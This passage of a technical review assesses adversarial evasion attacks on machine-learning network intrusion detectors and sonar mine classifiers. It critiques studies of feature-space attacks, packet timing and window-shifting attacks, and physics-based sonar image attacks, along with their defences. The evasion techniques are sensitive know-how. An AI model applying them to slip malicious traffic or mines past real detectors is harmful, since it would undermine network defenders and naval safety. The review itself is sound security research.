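The 30 features include the timestamp and a numeric code for each flow's identifier, and the attack could change both. A forest that had partly learned when the network attacks took place would score almost perfectly on unaltered data and fail after a small shift in time. That would explain these results at least as well as a general weakness of tree-based models. Zaro's proofs that two tree-based detectors could almost never be evaded within the changes allowed are also evidence against a general weakness.

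The accuracy figures are also a poor measure of evasion. They cover twelve classes, so mistaking one attack for another counts as an error, and the researchers altered benign flows as well as malicious ones. The researchers did not enforce relations between features, and they acknowledge that their attacks produce "broken network packet samples".

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) tested more detectors and measured evasion directly. It used 6.3 million flows from NF-UQ-NIDS, which merges several older datasets into a common format. Alatawi ran eight attacks against a surrogate neural network, then gave the altered malicious flows to the surrogate and fourteen other detectors, for which this was a black-box attack. The attacks could change any feature, and Alatawi describes the results as a test of features, without claiming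 that matching packets exist.

The paper gives the average success rate against undefended detectors as 41% in one place and 56% in another. The higher figure fits the paper's recall results. Average recall fell from 87% on unaltered malicious flows to 67% on a mixture of 230,879 unaltered and 205,224 altered ones, which implies that about 56% of the altered flows passed as benign.

The same calculation for single detectors gives about 82% for the surrogate, 71% for a random forest, 32% for a second neural network and 25% for LightGBM, which, like a random forest, combines many decision trees. Both the neural networks and the tree-based models include one detector with a high rate and one with a much lower rate, so the type of architecture alone is a poor guide to robustness. These rates include flows that a detector would have missed without any alteration. For example, one simple linear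 model let through about 72% of the altered flows, but it had already missed 57% of the unaltered ones.

Success rates varied as much between attacks as between detectors. The three attacks that transferred best, including PGD and the fast gradient sign method, had median success rates of 82% to 88%, while some others rarely worked on a detector other than the surrogate. An experiment with only one or two attacks could therefore make the same detector look either safe or highly vulnerable, depending on which attacks it used.

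### Attacks with limits on the features

In research sponsored by the US Army, Kumar and colleagues used statistical methods to try to keep altered flows realistic. Their tool, NetDiffuser, measures how strongly features correlate and lets the attack change only the weakly correlated ones. These were 16 of 39 features in UNSW-NB15, 30 of 77 in CICIDS2017 and 27 of 78 in CICDDoS2019, a dataset of flooding attacks. NetDiffuser then uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data step by step. It adds noise to a real flow, then gradually removes it. At each removal step, it uses the detector's gradient to adjust the permitted features, which requires white-box access.

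NetDiffuser's altered flows resembled real data much more closely than those from standard attacks, but they fooled the detector less often. On UNSW-NB15, the accuracy of a small neural network fell from 89.1% to 65.7% under NetDiffuser and to 16.4% under the plain fast gradient sign method.

An altered record can statistically resemble real data and still describe traffic that could not exist. Two features can have a weak linear correlation even when one is calculated partly from the other, as bytes per second is from duration. Kumar and colleagues accept that changing the minimum packet length affects the average length, but they consider the dependence weak enough to ignore. The denoising also regenerates the whole record, so the result may no longer describe the original attack, and they did not build packets to check.

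Zhang and colleagues enforced stricter rules. They looked for a universal perturbation, a single set of changes that an attacker can add to every malicious flow instead of computing a new set for each. Their target was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model chooses actions and receives rewards, here for correct labels. It gave future rewards almost no weight, so it was close to an ordinary classifier. It was 99.78% accurate on CICIDS2018 data with three types of attack.

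The attacker had full knowledge of the model but could freely change only five of its 76 features: the number of packets in each direction, the number of bytes in each direction and the duration. Zhang and colleagues recalculated eight more from these, such as packets per second and average packet size, and kept the other 63 fixed. Under these limits, a standard multi-step attack lost more than half of its effectiveness. Zaro, however, found that making the features arithmetically consistent made little difference. The most likely reason for the different results is that Zhang and colleagues kept most of the features fixed in addition to making them consistent.

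The standard attacks and a basic universal perturbation got at most about 40% of malicious flows past the detector. Zhang and colleagues then changed the algorithm's objective to favour perturbations that, when fed to the detector as though they were flows, produced nearly the same output as the altered flow. Such a perturbation dominates the original features. With the same rules and the same maximum change, the share of malicious flows labelled benign rose to about 90%. The standard attacks had therefore missed many possible evasions.

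These records come closer to real traffic than the others, but they still have problems:

- An intruder doesn't directly control the packets and bytes that the other machine sends back, which are two of the five free features.
- Duration and packet count together determine the average gap between packets, but the rules keep that average fixed while the other two change.
- The changes may be larger than they look, because the limit is a fraction of each feature's full range. If the largest flow in a dataset had 100,000 packets, a limit of 0.03 would allow a change of 3,000 packets, even to a flow that originally had ten.

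Zhang and colleagues argue that attackers can pad packets, split them, add traffic and change its timing. Attackers can make each change separately, but Zhang and colleagues did not produce a flow with the required combination.

### Training detectors to resist

The most common defence is adversarial training, which trains the detector on attacked examples. In the notation used earlier, it looks for model parameters *θ* that

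minimise 𝔼[max *J*(*θ*, *x* + *d*, *y*)], with the maximum over all ‖*d*‖ ≤ *ε*

The inner maximisation finds the most damaging change within the limit, and the outer minimisation adjusts the model to withstand it. In practice, researchers cannot solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network, so they approximate it with an attack such as PGD. The defence is therefore limited by the strength of the attack used in training.

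Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, tested adversarial training on UNSW-NB15, with and without an addition they call layer-wise regularisation. This addition measures how much an attack disturbs each layer of the neural network and adds a weighted penalty for the disturbance. The penalty weights are learned during training, so that the most sensitive layers should receive the most weight.

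| Model | Accuracy, unaltered flows | Errors, fast gradient sign | Errors, PGD | Errors, transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.2% | 87.5% | 91.1% | 84.7% |
| Adversarial training | 94.9% | 73.0% | 71.3% | 61.7% |
| With layer-wise regularisation | 95.0% | 68.6% | 66.8% | 57.5% |

Neither defence reduced accuracy on unaltered traffic, but with either one the network still misclassified most altered flows, which is worse than guessing at random between the two classes. Nasir and colleagues call the error figures attack success rates, but the figures are 100% minus accuracy, so they include false alarms.

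Even these modest gains may be overstated. PGD should be the stronger attack, yet it did slightly worse than the one-step method against both defended networks. This may be because it took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move only 0.1 from its random starting point, although the limit on changes was 0.3. A more thorough search would probably have found more evasions.

The learned weights in the layer-wise part started at 1 and ended near −19, which turned the penalty for sensitivity into a reward. The layers did become less sensitive during training, but the other terms in the training objective must have caused this. The attacker could use the defended network's own gradients, which is a basic form of adapting to the defence. Nasir and colleagues left attacks designed specifically against their method to future work.

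Alatawi reports far better results. Adversarial training reduced the attacks' average success rate from 56% to 25%, and an ensemble of adversarially trained LightGBM models reduced it to 3%. Combining detectors that had not been adversarially trained did not help on average, with success rates of 52% to 60%, probably because the detectors shared the same weaknesses.

The trained ensemble seems to lose little accuracy on clean traffic. It sorts flows into normal, malicious and altered, and its average recall across the three classes was 98%, so its recall on each class was at least about 94%. However, if all the errors were on normal flows, a busy network would still have hundreds of thousands of false alerts a day.

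The 3% is harder to interpret because Alatawi trained the ensemble on 820,903 altered flows and tested it on 205,224 others from the same eight attacks, run with the same software against the same surrogate. Another classifier identified the attack behind an altered flow with 97% accuracy, so the attacks leave recognisable traces. The ensemble may have learned those traces without becoming much harder to fool in general. Even among the eight, one attack that estimates gradients from repeated queries still succeeded 27% of the time. Alatawi generated all the altered flows before training the defence, so no attacker responded to it. An attacker who built a surrogate of the defended ensemble would be a much better test.

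### Detecting altered traffic

A defender can also add a filter that looks for signs of tampering, without changing the intrusion detector itself. Kumar and colleagues designed NetDiffuser partly to get past such filters. One filter, Artifact, looks for unusual activity inside the detector's neural network. On UNSW-NB15, it ranked a flow altered by the fast gradient sign method as more suspicious than an unaltered one 99.9% of the time. With NetDiffuser's flows, the figure was 50%, the same as guessing. The figure for a second filter, MANDA, fell less, from 92% to 76%. NetDiffuser didn't optimise against either filter directly, so an attack that did might evade them more often.

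The paper's main claim is that NetDiffuser raises attack success by up to 29.93 percentage points, but it measures success as the accuracy lost after MANDA has removed suspicious flows. The largest gain came from a five-layer network on CICDDoS2019. NetDiffuser reduced that network's accuracy from 99.8% to 97.4% without MANDA and to 64.4% with it, so nearly all of the loss appeared only when the defence was on. Turning MANDA off would still be unsafe, because it raised the same network's accuracy under the fast gradient sign method from 66.0% to 94.3%.

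Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, built filters for a different kind of detector, based on an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal traffic. It reconstructs unfamiliar traffic badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests an intrusion. The attack they studied, PANDA, turns 235 packets into a black-and-white image with one row per packet and changes only the 32 columns that encode the time since the previous packet.

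Their first filter measures how much of the reconstruction error lies in those timing columns. It caught all but 111 of 39,058 altered images and wrongly flagged two of 39,058 unaltered ones. However, it caught only 28% and 24% of the altered images for two types of scan involving one smart light bulb. The second filter uses a small autoencoder trained only on timing. It caught 1,323 of 1,342 altered samples, with one false alarm.

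Both filters check the same fields that PANDA alters, and Bunzel and Siwakoti assume that the attacker doesn't know about the filters. They acknowledge that an attacker who altered other fields, or optimised against the filters, might get through.

They also saved the altered traffic as packets and read it back, which the other experiments in this section did not do, and most of the evasion disappeared. Packet files store times in whole microseconds, and each packet has to come after the one before it, so saving the traffic undid part of the carefully chosen timing. The autoencoder's scores returned almost to their levels before the attack. The first filter's results therefore come from images in the computer's memory that evaded the detector but that nobody had sent as traffic. The second filter worked on the saved packets, most of which the original detector would probably have caught anyway.

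## Laboratory experiments that alter the packets themselves

An attacker who has to send real packets faces other problems besides the loss of evasion that Bunzel and Siwakoti saw. The connection must keep working, and the attack must still do harm. The defender's software also recomputes every feature from the packets that arrive, so the features reflect any side effects of the attacker's changes.

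Researchers can test the recomputation without a network by editing a capture, which is a stored recording of traffic, and running the feature extraction again. This is much better than editing feature lists, but the rest of the capture doesn't adjust to the edit. If an attacker delays a packet on a live network, the server's reply also comes later, but in an edited capture the reply keeps its original timing. Verkerken, D’hooge and colleagues (2026), in *What is the Problem Space?*, examined 201 papers on attacks against learned intrusion detectors and found only 12 that collected original data from a real network.

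The main designs differ in what the attacker needs to know. *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) starts with an attacker who knows which features the detector computes. *When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift* (Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi, 2024) assumes one who knows nothing about the detector. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) lets the attacker learn from the detector's reactions. In the Phantom State Attack, which Ennaji and colleagues designed for industrial networks, the attacker observes only the timing of their own packets.

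| Study | What the attacker needs | Altered traffic sent over a network? | Harm checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | The detector's features or a guess at them, and some benign traffic | Replayed between virtual machines | Final effect measured for two of six attacks |
| Apruzzese and colleagues | Nothing about the detector | No, edited captures | Packets kept valid by design |
| Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini | Readings of the detector's workload and delays | Described for the probing, but the reported changes are to features | No check reported |
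| Ennaji and colleagues | The timing of their own packets and a guess at the detector's time windows | No, edited captures | No check reported |

### Searching for a disguise when the features are known

Han and colleagues target detectors that don't inspect the contents of packets. Many detectors skip this step because it is slow and encryption often makes it impossible. The attacker never sees the detector's output, but collects benign traffic from a network they control and uses it to train two neural networks. The first learns to turn a malicious item's list of features into a similar list that looks benign. The second learns to tell these lists from real benign ones and serves as the surrogate for the detector.

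The resulting list, here called *g*, is only a goal, because no real traffic may have exactly those features. The attacker therefore looks for real traffic that comes close. In the notation used earlier, they

minimise distance(*φ*(*z*′), *g*), over versions *z*′ that leave the attack intact

The feature extraction *φ* has no usable gradient, so the search uses a swarm of candidate versions of the attack that move towards the best ones found so far. The search can change the time gaps between the original packets and insert extra packets that the target machine should ignore, but it can't delete or reorder the originals. In the main tests, it could add at most half as many packets as the original attack contained, and the attack could take at most five times as long.

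The main target was Kitsune, a NIDS that uses a set of autoencoders and computes its features packet by packet. The table gives the attack success rates against it, counted in packets.

| Malicious traffic | All features known | Half known | None known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet scanning for devices | 99.4% | 98.8% | 83.5% |
| Fuzzing (malformed input) | 98.7% | 98.6% | 82.7% |
| Port scan | 97.7% | 72.7% | 35.6% |
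| Flood from one source | 78.5% | 68.8% | 53.2% |
| Password guessing | 71.8% | 52.4% | 49.5% |
| Distributed flood | 55.9% | 41.2% | 33.1% |

An attacker in the last column guessed at the detector's features by computing those that published detectors commonly use. Han and colleagues conclude that even this attacker is strong, mainly because the detector's scores fell almost as far as with full knowledge of the features. But an alert depends on whether the score passes a threshold, and by that measure, knowing the features mattered a lot for some attacks. The distributed flood's scores, for example, fell by more than 99.99%, but the flood had been so abnormal to begin with that Kitsune still caught 44% of the packets it had caught before.

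Detectors that used features of whole flows were somewhat harder to evade. With botnet traffic, the evasion rate against Kitsune's model fell from 99.4% to 38.9% when the researchers gave it flow features. Across six kinds of model with flow features, evasion rates ranged from 31% to 85% for the botnet and from 26% to 50% for the distributed flood.

A better search might have raised all these rates. The researchers also tested an earlier white-box attack, which had access to the detector's scores, and it did worse than theirs against every model. Against one model, it succeeded with 0.5% of the botnet packets, compared with 33.6% for the new attack. Access to the scores can't hurt an attacker, who could always ignore them, so the earlier attack must have searched badly. The new attack may also have missed the best disguises.

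To check whether the altered traffic could still do harm, Han and colleagues replayed the original and altered versions between virtual machines. The botnet still found eight open devices, and the port scan still found three open ports. They couldn't measure the final effect of the other four attacks. For example, they didn't know the real password of the server under attack, so they counted password guesses and found 60 in both versions.

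Disguising the attacks also slowed or weakened them. The port scan took 27 seconds instead of 6.6, which would hardly matter to a patient intruder. The two floods lost 36% and 39% of the bandwidth that makes them harmful.

The replay tested whether the traffic caused harm but not whether it evaded detection, and Han and colleagues report no detection rates for it. They describe the attack as offline for now and expect replay to turn it into a live one. That is plausible, but a live network could change the packet timing that the search had chosen.

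As a defence, the researchers ran the attack, identified the features it exploited most and removed a fifth of them. This reduced evasion by more than 50% in most cases and changed the detector's ordinary performance by less than 5%. Adversarial training was much less effective. It taught the model about the benign-looking goals, but the attacker could still exploit the same weak features when altering the traffic.

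### Changing packets blind

Apruzzese and colleagues study attackers who make a change without knowing how it will affect the detector. They combine this with concept drift, the gradual change in a network's traffic that makes an older detector less accurate. A real attacker wouldn't know how much accuracy a detector had lost to drift and might try to disguise traffic that the detector would have missed anyway.

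The experiments used several years of public network traffic captures from an organisation with more than 300 computers. The attack added a little random padding to malicious packets, kept each packet within its maximum length and corrected its checksum, the number that lets the receiver spot damaged data. The experiments tested 48 detectors in two cases, one covering eight days and the other four years. The padding lowered the detection rate under drift, but some changes helped the defender instead.

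This is roughly what the theory predicts. Padding moves the features in a direction unrelated to the detector's boundary, much like the random changes that did little damage in Zaro's experiment. If drift has already put a malicious flow on the benign side, a change made without regard to that boundary may push it back.

elShehaby and Matrawy repeated the attack on four models and found that it could reduce detection, but inconsistently. They also tried a defence similar to the one that Han and colleagues proposed, which excludes features that an attacker can easily change. It countered the padding without hurting ordinary performance, except in a version that masked the features only after training.

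A revised version of *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) nevertheless counts the padding among the few practical attacks in the literature, because it needs no knowledge of the model and no feedback. "Practical" here describes what the attacker needs and is little indication of how often the attack works.

Padded packets may no longer work as intended. The receiving computer accepts a packet with a correct checksum, but the program that reads the contents may not be able to handle the extra bytes. Verkerken, Apruzzese and colleagues add that larger packets use more bandwidth, so they might not reach the receiver in the order shown in the edited capture. They also doubt that an attacker could add an exact number of bytes to one chosen packet, especially when the contents are encrypted.

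### Using the detector's reactions as feedback

Attackers could choose their changes better if they knew how the detector responded, but outsiders usually can't query a NIDS and see its output. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini try to get around this with side channels, which are indirect signs of what a system is doing. The attacker sends slightly altered traffic and records response time, processor use, memory use, dropped packets and processing delay. A statistical method finds when these readings shift, and further tests estimate which features of the traffic caused the shifts.

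The attack targeted a random forest trained on CICIDS2018 data. The procedure selected four features to change, which were flow duration, total packets, packets per second, and bytes per second. After the attacker changed them, recall fell from 97% to 44% and accuracy from 99.25% to 48%. Assuming the flows missed before the attack were still missed afterward, the attack success rate was about 55%.

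The paper presents this as a strict black-box attack, but an outsider has no obvious way to read the processor and memory use of a monitoring machine that only receives a copy of the traffic. An intruder with that much access to the detector could probably use a simpler attack.

It is also doubtful that the readings show which features lead the model to flag traffic as suspicious. All four selected features measure the volume or duration of traffic, and more traffic makes a monitoring machine busier regardless of the model's output. The statistics are also loose in places. For processor use, the paper treats a p-value of 0.24 as support for one feature, although its own significance threshold is 0.05.

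The experiment probably altered benign flows as well as malicious ones, which an intruder normally can't do. Before the attack, precision, the share of alerts that are correct, was 97%. Disguising only malicious flows would have reduced the number of correct alerts but not false ones, lowering precision to about 94%. Instead, it fell to 48%. The figures from before and after the attack also imply different data, since the first set fits a test in which about one flow in eight was malicious and the second fits one in which half were.

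Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini describe injecting modified packets into the network, but their final attack adds an amount to each selected feature separately, so their evidence about evasion belongs with the feature-space experiments. Their idea of silent probing deserves a better test, in which the attacker uses only signs visible from outside, such as delays in the server's replies.

They also trained an anomaly detector to look for the altered traffic. It caught only 16%, which they take as proof of stealth. However, they included altered traffic in its training data, and this type of detector relies on anomalies being rare.

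### Moving packets across time windows

The Phantom State Attack exploits the time windows into which industrial detectors group packets, and it needs neither the detector's output nor a surrogate model. In the experiment, each window lasted two seconds and began when the previous one ended. For each flow in each window, software computed five features: the number of packets, the number of bytes, the duration, and the mean and standard deviation of the gaps between packets.

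The weakness comes from the hard boundary between windows. Suppose eight packets of a flow arrive between 1.8 and 1.95 seconds, one window ends at two seconds, and the model flags any flow with more than six packets in a window. If the attacker delays the last four packets by 0.2 seconds, they fall into the next window. Each window then contains four packets, and the model flags neither. In the middle of a window, the same delay would change the gaps between packets but not the count, so the model would still flag the flow.

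The attacker observes the timing of their own traffic and guesses the length and starting point of the detector's windows. They then shift a packet in time only if they can move it across the nearest window edge within a limit, which is the smaller of a fixed timing budget and the standard deviation of the gaps between packets in that flow. This limit is meant to keep the shifts within the flow's normal variation.

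The timing budgets ranged from 0.1 to 1 second. In a two-second window, every packet is within a second of an edge, and if packets arrive evenly, about 10% are within 0.1 seconds of one. The results fit this well. On average, 8.7% of the targeted packets changed windows at the smallest budget and 78.4% at the largest, so the largest budget lets the attacker rearrange most of a flow.

Ennaji and colleagues used fourteen categories of attack from two datasets, ToN-IoT and DataSense, the second of which comes from a test network of 40 industrial devices. They left out two other ToN-IoT categories because too few flows had the three packets that their attack needs. They trained a neural network and two methods that combine decision trees, random forest and XGBoost, and ran every test with five random seeds. The table shows the average success rates at the largest budget, counted in windows.

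| Dataset and category | Random forest | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToN-IoT: backdoor | 22.5% | 17.0% | 23.5% |
| ToN-IoT: denial of service | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| ToN-IoT: distributed denial of service | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ToN-IoT: scanning | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| ToN-IoT: interception | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ToN-IoT: ransomware | 6.1% | 5.6% | 40.7% |
| ToN-IoT: password attacks | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
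| DataSense: denial of service | 79.4% | 81.1% | 91.4% |
| DataSense: distributed denial of service | 86.7% | 84.5% | 96.3% |
| DataSense: malware | 10.4% | 9.8% | 27.8% |
| DataSense: interception | 24.8% | 26.5% | 53.4% |
| DataSense: web attacks | 7.9% | 6.4% | 13.4% |
| DataSense: password guessing | 28.8% | 26.5% | 65.0% |
| DataSense: reconnaissance | 5.7% | 7.0% | 61.4% |

On ransomware traffic, the neural network's accuracy fell from 76.6% to 49.3% as the budget rose from 0.1 to 1 second, while both tree-based models stayed above 88%. The neural network was less accurate on this traffic even before the attack, which explains part of the gap. Some of the averages also varied widely across seeds, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points for the neural network's success rate on ransomware and 40 points on password guessing. The interception categories had only about 16 usable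 flows.

The highest success rates should be discounted more than the others. The two denial-of-service categories in DataSense are slow connection-exhaustion attacks, which tie up a server by keeping many connections open while sending very little on each. A window may then contain only one or two packets from a flow. If the attacker moves them all out, the window produces no record, which counts as an evasion in the main success rate. But the packets are now in the neighbouring window, where the model may still flag them and give the operator the same warning two seconds earlier or later.

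Ennaji and colleagues point out this problem and define a second success rate that covers only windows that still exist, but they give no figures for it. It is therefore unclear how much of the 96.3% is real evasion. The neural network was still 92.3% accurate on denial-of-service traffic in DataSense, although the attack succeeded with 91.4% of the windows the network had detected. Emptied windows may partly explain this, because a window without a record can't count as an error.

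They describe three other tests without reporting the results, and each matters for judging the attack:

- In one, the attacker guesses the windows wrongly. Common software uses only a few window lengths, so the length may be easy to guess, but the starting point could depend on when somebody switched the monitor on. With the wrong starting point, packets would cross the real edges mostly by luck.
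- Another allows only delays, as for a device that sits between two machines and can hold packets back but can't send them early. Packets just after an edge would then be out of reach at small budgets. Even an attacker who controls the sender can't answer a server's message before it arrives.
- The last replaces the targeted shifts with random ones. Without it, the success rates don't show how much of the effect comes from the window edges and how much from disturbed timing in general.

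Ennaji and colleagues tested monitors that look for timing changes in the backdoor traffic. A monitor of the gaps between packets and a check on the consistency of windows each missed more than 91% of the altered traffic at every budget. The gap monitor's result follows partly from its design, because it uses the same measure of normal variation that limits the attacker. A monitor that compared expected with actual packet times missed 92.2% at the smallest budget but only 34.3% at the largest. With all four monitors combined, the attacker escaped detection 83.6% of the time at the smallest budget and 34.0% at the largest.

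So the attacker has to choose between moving enough packets to fool the model and staying hidden from a timing monitor. But the paper reports no false alarm rates for the monitors, and a busy industrial network has many ordinary delays that could set them off. The experiment used only fixed windows that did not overlap. A defender might use overlapping windows or start them at random times, which would make the edges harder to exploit.

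For comparison, the researchers ran an attack that repeatedly queried the random forest and changed the features directly. It succeeded more often than the Phantom State Attack on backdoor traffic, the only category for which they compare the two. Across seven categories, it needed between 10 and 328,870 queries, while the Phantom State Attack needed none. They ran it with only one seed, and it could produce feature lists that no real traffic has, so the comparison is more reliable for the number of queries than for relative success.

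An earlier timing attack called TANTRA didn't need queries either. According to Ennaji and colleagues, it evaded three anomaly detectors 99.99% of the time on average by imitating the timing of benign traffic. But the attacker first needed a recording of benign traffic from the target network. The Phantom State Attack doesn't need a recording, but it succeeds much less often.

Its traffic is also less clearly realistic than the method suggests. The researchers checked whether the packet count, duration and gaps in each altered window were consistent with each other. Depending on the budget, between 2.6% and 15.1% of backdoor windows failed, as did up to 47.7% of ransomware windows. The failures are odd because software had recomputed every feature from packet times. The researchers attribute them to edge cases in windows with few packets. Another possible cause is that the published algorithm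 shifts each packet separately, with no step to keep packets in order, although the paper states that the order doesn't change.

All of this work used stored captures. A delay of up to a second probably wouldn't stop ransomware or a slow connection-exhaustion attack, so the attacks may well still do harm on a live network. It is less certain that they would still evade detection, because a live network adds its own delays and the timing of the other machine's replies would also change.

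### Running a different command instead

Verkerken and colleagues argue that most attackers would not edit captures, because an attacker controls a computer, not the router that records its traffic. The easiest way for the attacker to produce different packets is to run a different command or program that achieves the same goal. The attacker can't calculate how this will change the features, and it may not evade detection, but the attack software produces valid packets and maintains working connections.

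The experiment took place on a home network with more than 35 active devices. A laptop used a common password-guessing program to run two versions of an attack against another machine. The commands differed by one character, which changed how many guesses the program made before opening a new connection. Five kinds of model were trained on one version and detected it almost perfectly. When tested on the other version, four missed all of it and the fifth caught 49%. With the two versions swapped, three models missed everything and two caught everything.

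This is some of the strongest evidence of evasion in real packets, since the altered attack ran on a working network and made real login attempts. The evasion required no optimisation. However, the detectors' only malicious training examples came from one version of one attack. Broader training didn't necessarily help. In a related test with simulated traffic, models trained on every attack in CICIDS2017 caught between almost none and 21% of the changed version. Their training data didn't include the changed version, and adding it might well close this particular gap.

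Cruder changes to timing were much less effective. The researchers simulated 24 combinations of delay, packet loss and other disturbances on the attacker's connection. A real attacker would need full control of the computer to create them. One of ten models failed completely, but the other nine still caught between 73% and 99% of the attack. This suggests that disturbing the timing is not enough by itself, although these models classified whole flows, and an attack might still work against models that classify fixed time windows.

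They also checked whether editing data could have predicted the effect of the changed command. One version makes up to six times as many guesses per connection, so they multiplied or divided the packet and byte counts by six and recalculated the dependent features. They then tested the edited flows on models trained on real traffic from the version being imitated. Two models behaved as they did with the real traffic. The other three caught nearly all of the real flows but missed every edited one, so the edited data alone would have wrongly shown complete evasion of those models.

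## Laboratory experiments on sonar images of the seabed

Researchers have published far fewer attacks on sonar classifiers than on network detectors. The 2024 survey of sonar deep learning by Aubard and colleagues lists only four papers on adversarial attacks and none that formally verifies a network. One of the four added random noise with no attacker, and another altered recordings of ships' sounds. The other two deliberately altered images of the seabed. Few if any similar papers seem to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, though navies may have done more in secret.

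### Performance without an attacker

*Mine-JEPA* uses a public set of 1,170 side-scan images. Only 304 of them contain marked objects, with 437 mine-like contacts and 231 other objects on the bottom. The researchers first trained a network on about 153,000 small unlabelled patches cut from the images to learn the general structure of sonar data. They then trained it on a few hundred labelled patches to separate mine-like contacts from everything else. The network found about 91% of the mine-like contacts in the test set, compared with 88% for a model that other researchers pretrained on 1.7 billion images. The network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.935.

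The test set had only 86 patches. Judging by the sizes of the training and test sets, about 43 showed mine-like contacts. If so, the network missed about four, and its lead over the larger model is roughly one contact. A 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from about 78% to 96%. The unlabelled training also used every image in the dataset, including the test images. A navy surveying a new area could not train on images of that area in advance.

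The researchers report no false alarm rate. If half the patches were mines, the F1 score and recall imply that the network wrongly flagged about 4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, running it over all 153,000 patches would produce about 6,000 false alarms for 437 mine-like contacts, although some would be duplicates because the patches overlap. The network also had trouble with clutter. When it sorted patches into mines, other objects and bare seabed, the best F1 score was 0.820 overall and 0.734 for the other objects.

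Moore, Hurt and Malof (2026), in *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*, used far more data, with 500,000 patches from three locations. A simpler program had selected each patch because something in it reflected sound strongly. They tested every network on a location left out of its training, which is much closer to a real mission than a random split. The best F1 score was 92.2%, compared with about 70% for two smaller networks from earlier research. The researchers call the objects "targets" and do not identify them as mines.

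The researchers adjusted the data so that about one patch in five was a target. If precision and recall were both 92.2%, the best network missed about 8% of the targets and wrongly flagged about 1.8% of the other patches. However, the validation data had only one target for every 159 other patches, and at the same error rates the network would raise about three false alarms there for each target it found. Performance at a fourth location would probably be somewhat lower, because the researchers used scores from the test locations to choose the alert threshold and some of the training settings.

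### Why scarce images make the results fragile

Blanford and Williams point out in *Understanding model fidelity for training synthetic aperture sonar image classifiers* that training a sonar classifier takes many unique observations of the targets, but the available data is often limited. With few examples, a classifier's performance can depend heavily on choices unrelated to mines. The table gives F1 scores from Moore and colleagues for three of their larger networks.

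| Training | ConvNeXt-Base | Swin-Base | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar images only | 32.9% | 68.1% | 70.7% |
| Ordinary photographs first, then sonar | 87.7% | 87.3% | 85.2% |
| The same, with tuned safeguards against overfitting | 91.2% | 92.2% | 90.3% |

ConvNeXt was by far the worst of the three without photographs and the best with them. *Mine-JEPA* also reports surprising results from pretraining, which usually shows a network several altered versions of each image. Alterations designed for colour photographs gave a three-class F1 score of 0.312, well below the 0.557 achieved without pretraining. Alterations suited to sonar raised the score to 0.725. Adding synthetic sonar patches helped two pretraining methods, made almost no difference to a third and reduced the score of a fourth from 0.774 to 0.693.

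A network trained on few examples may also learn the background instead of the object. If most of the mines in its training images lie on sand, it may treat sand as evidence of a mine and do badly on gravel. *Supervised Contrastive Machine Unlearning of Background Bias in Sonar Image Classification* (2025) is about removing this bias and also describes simulated datasets meant to make up for the shortage of real images. Real datasets are growing too, and *Dual frequency side scan sonar image fusion* (2026) uses more than 9,000 pairs of images from sea trials. However, a large dataset showing a few objects in one bay would help less than a smaller one from many places.

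Scarce data also limits what attack experiments can show. If a classifier depends on accidental features of a small dataset, an attack may exploit those features, and its success rate may be a poor guide to how well it would work against a classifier trained on a navy's own archive.

### The brightness of a sonar image

An attacker who changes pixels freely can easily produce an image that no sonar would record. One way to limit this is to work with the physical quantities that determine how bright each point is. A common approximation treats the seabed as a Lambertian surface, which scatters sound in such a way that the brightness depends on how directly the sound strikes it. Lei, Rajani and colleagues (2025), in *PhysDNet*, write this as

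*I* = *ρ* · cos *θ* · *L*

*I* is the brightness of a point in the image, and *ρ* is the reflectivity of the seabed there, which depends on the material. *θ* is the angle between the incoming sound and a line perpendicular to the surface, and *L* accounts for the sound lost on the way. When a surface faces the sonar directly, cos *θ* is 1. If the surface tilts away by 60 degrees, cos *θ* falls to 0.5 and the point is half as bright.

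In a real scene these quantities are linked. Lei and colleagues calculate the angle at each point from the height of the seabed there and at neighbouring points, and use the same heights to work out which points lie in shadow. Raising one point therefore changes the angles around it and may put the seabed behind it in shadow.

### An attack that uses the physics

*Lambertian-based Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning-based Underwater Side-Scan Sonar Image Classification* (2023) introduced the Lambertian Adversarial Sonar Attack (LASA). The attack uses the Lambertian model to split an image into three parameters, changes those parameters in the direction that increases the classifier's error, and rebuilds the image from them. The chain rule gives the direction. In the notation above, with *J* as the classifier's loss, the slope for reflectivity is

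∂*J*/∂*ρ* = (∂*J*/∂*I*) · cos *θ* · *L*

The first factor is the ordinary pixel gradient, and the other two convert it into a gradient for the physical quantity. They also limit the attack in dark areas. Where almost no sound returns, cos *θ* · *L* is close to zero, so even a large change in reflectivity leaves the point dark. An ordinary pixel attack, however, could put a faint pattern inside an acoustic shadow.

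The researchers tested LASA on side-scan images in three categories. A single-step version of the attack reduced the accuracy of a well-trained ResNet-101, a standard image network, to 7.3%, compared with about 33% for random guessing among three equally common categories. A multi-step version reduced accuracy to zero. When the attack had to produce a particular wrong label, it succeeded 97% of the time. This figure is the most relevant to mine detection, because a mine layer needs the network to label a mine "harmless".

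These changes were made deliberately, with access to the classifier's gradients. LASA did much better than existing attacks designed for photographs, but the comparison is hard to interpret. A limit on changes to physical parameters isn't equivalent to a limit on changes to pixels, so some of LASA's advantage may come from larger changes to the image. Adversarial training with LASA images made the classifier more robust.

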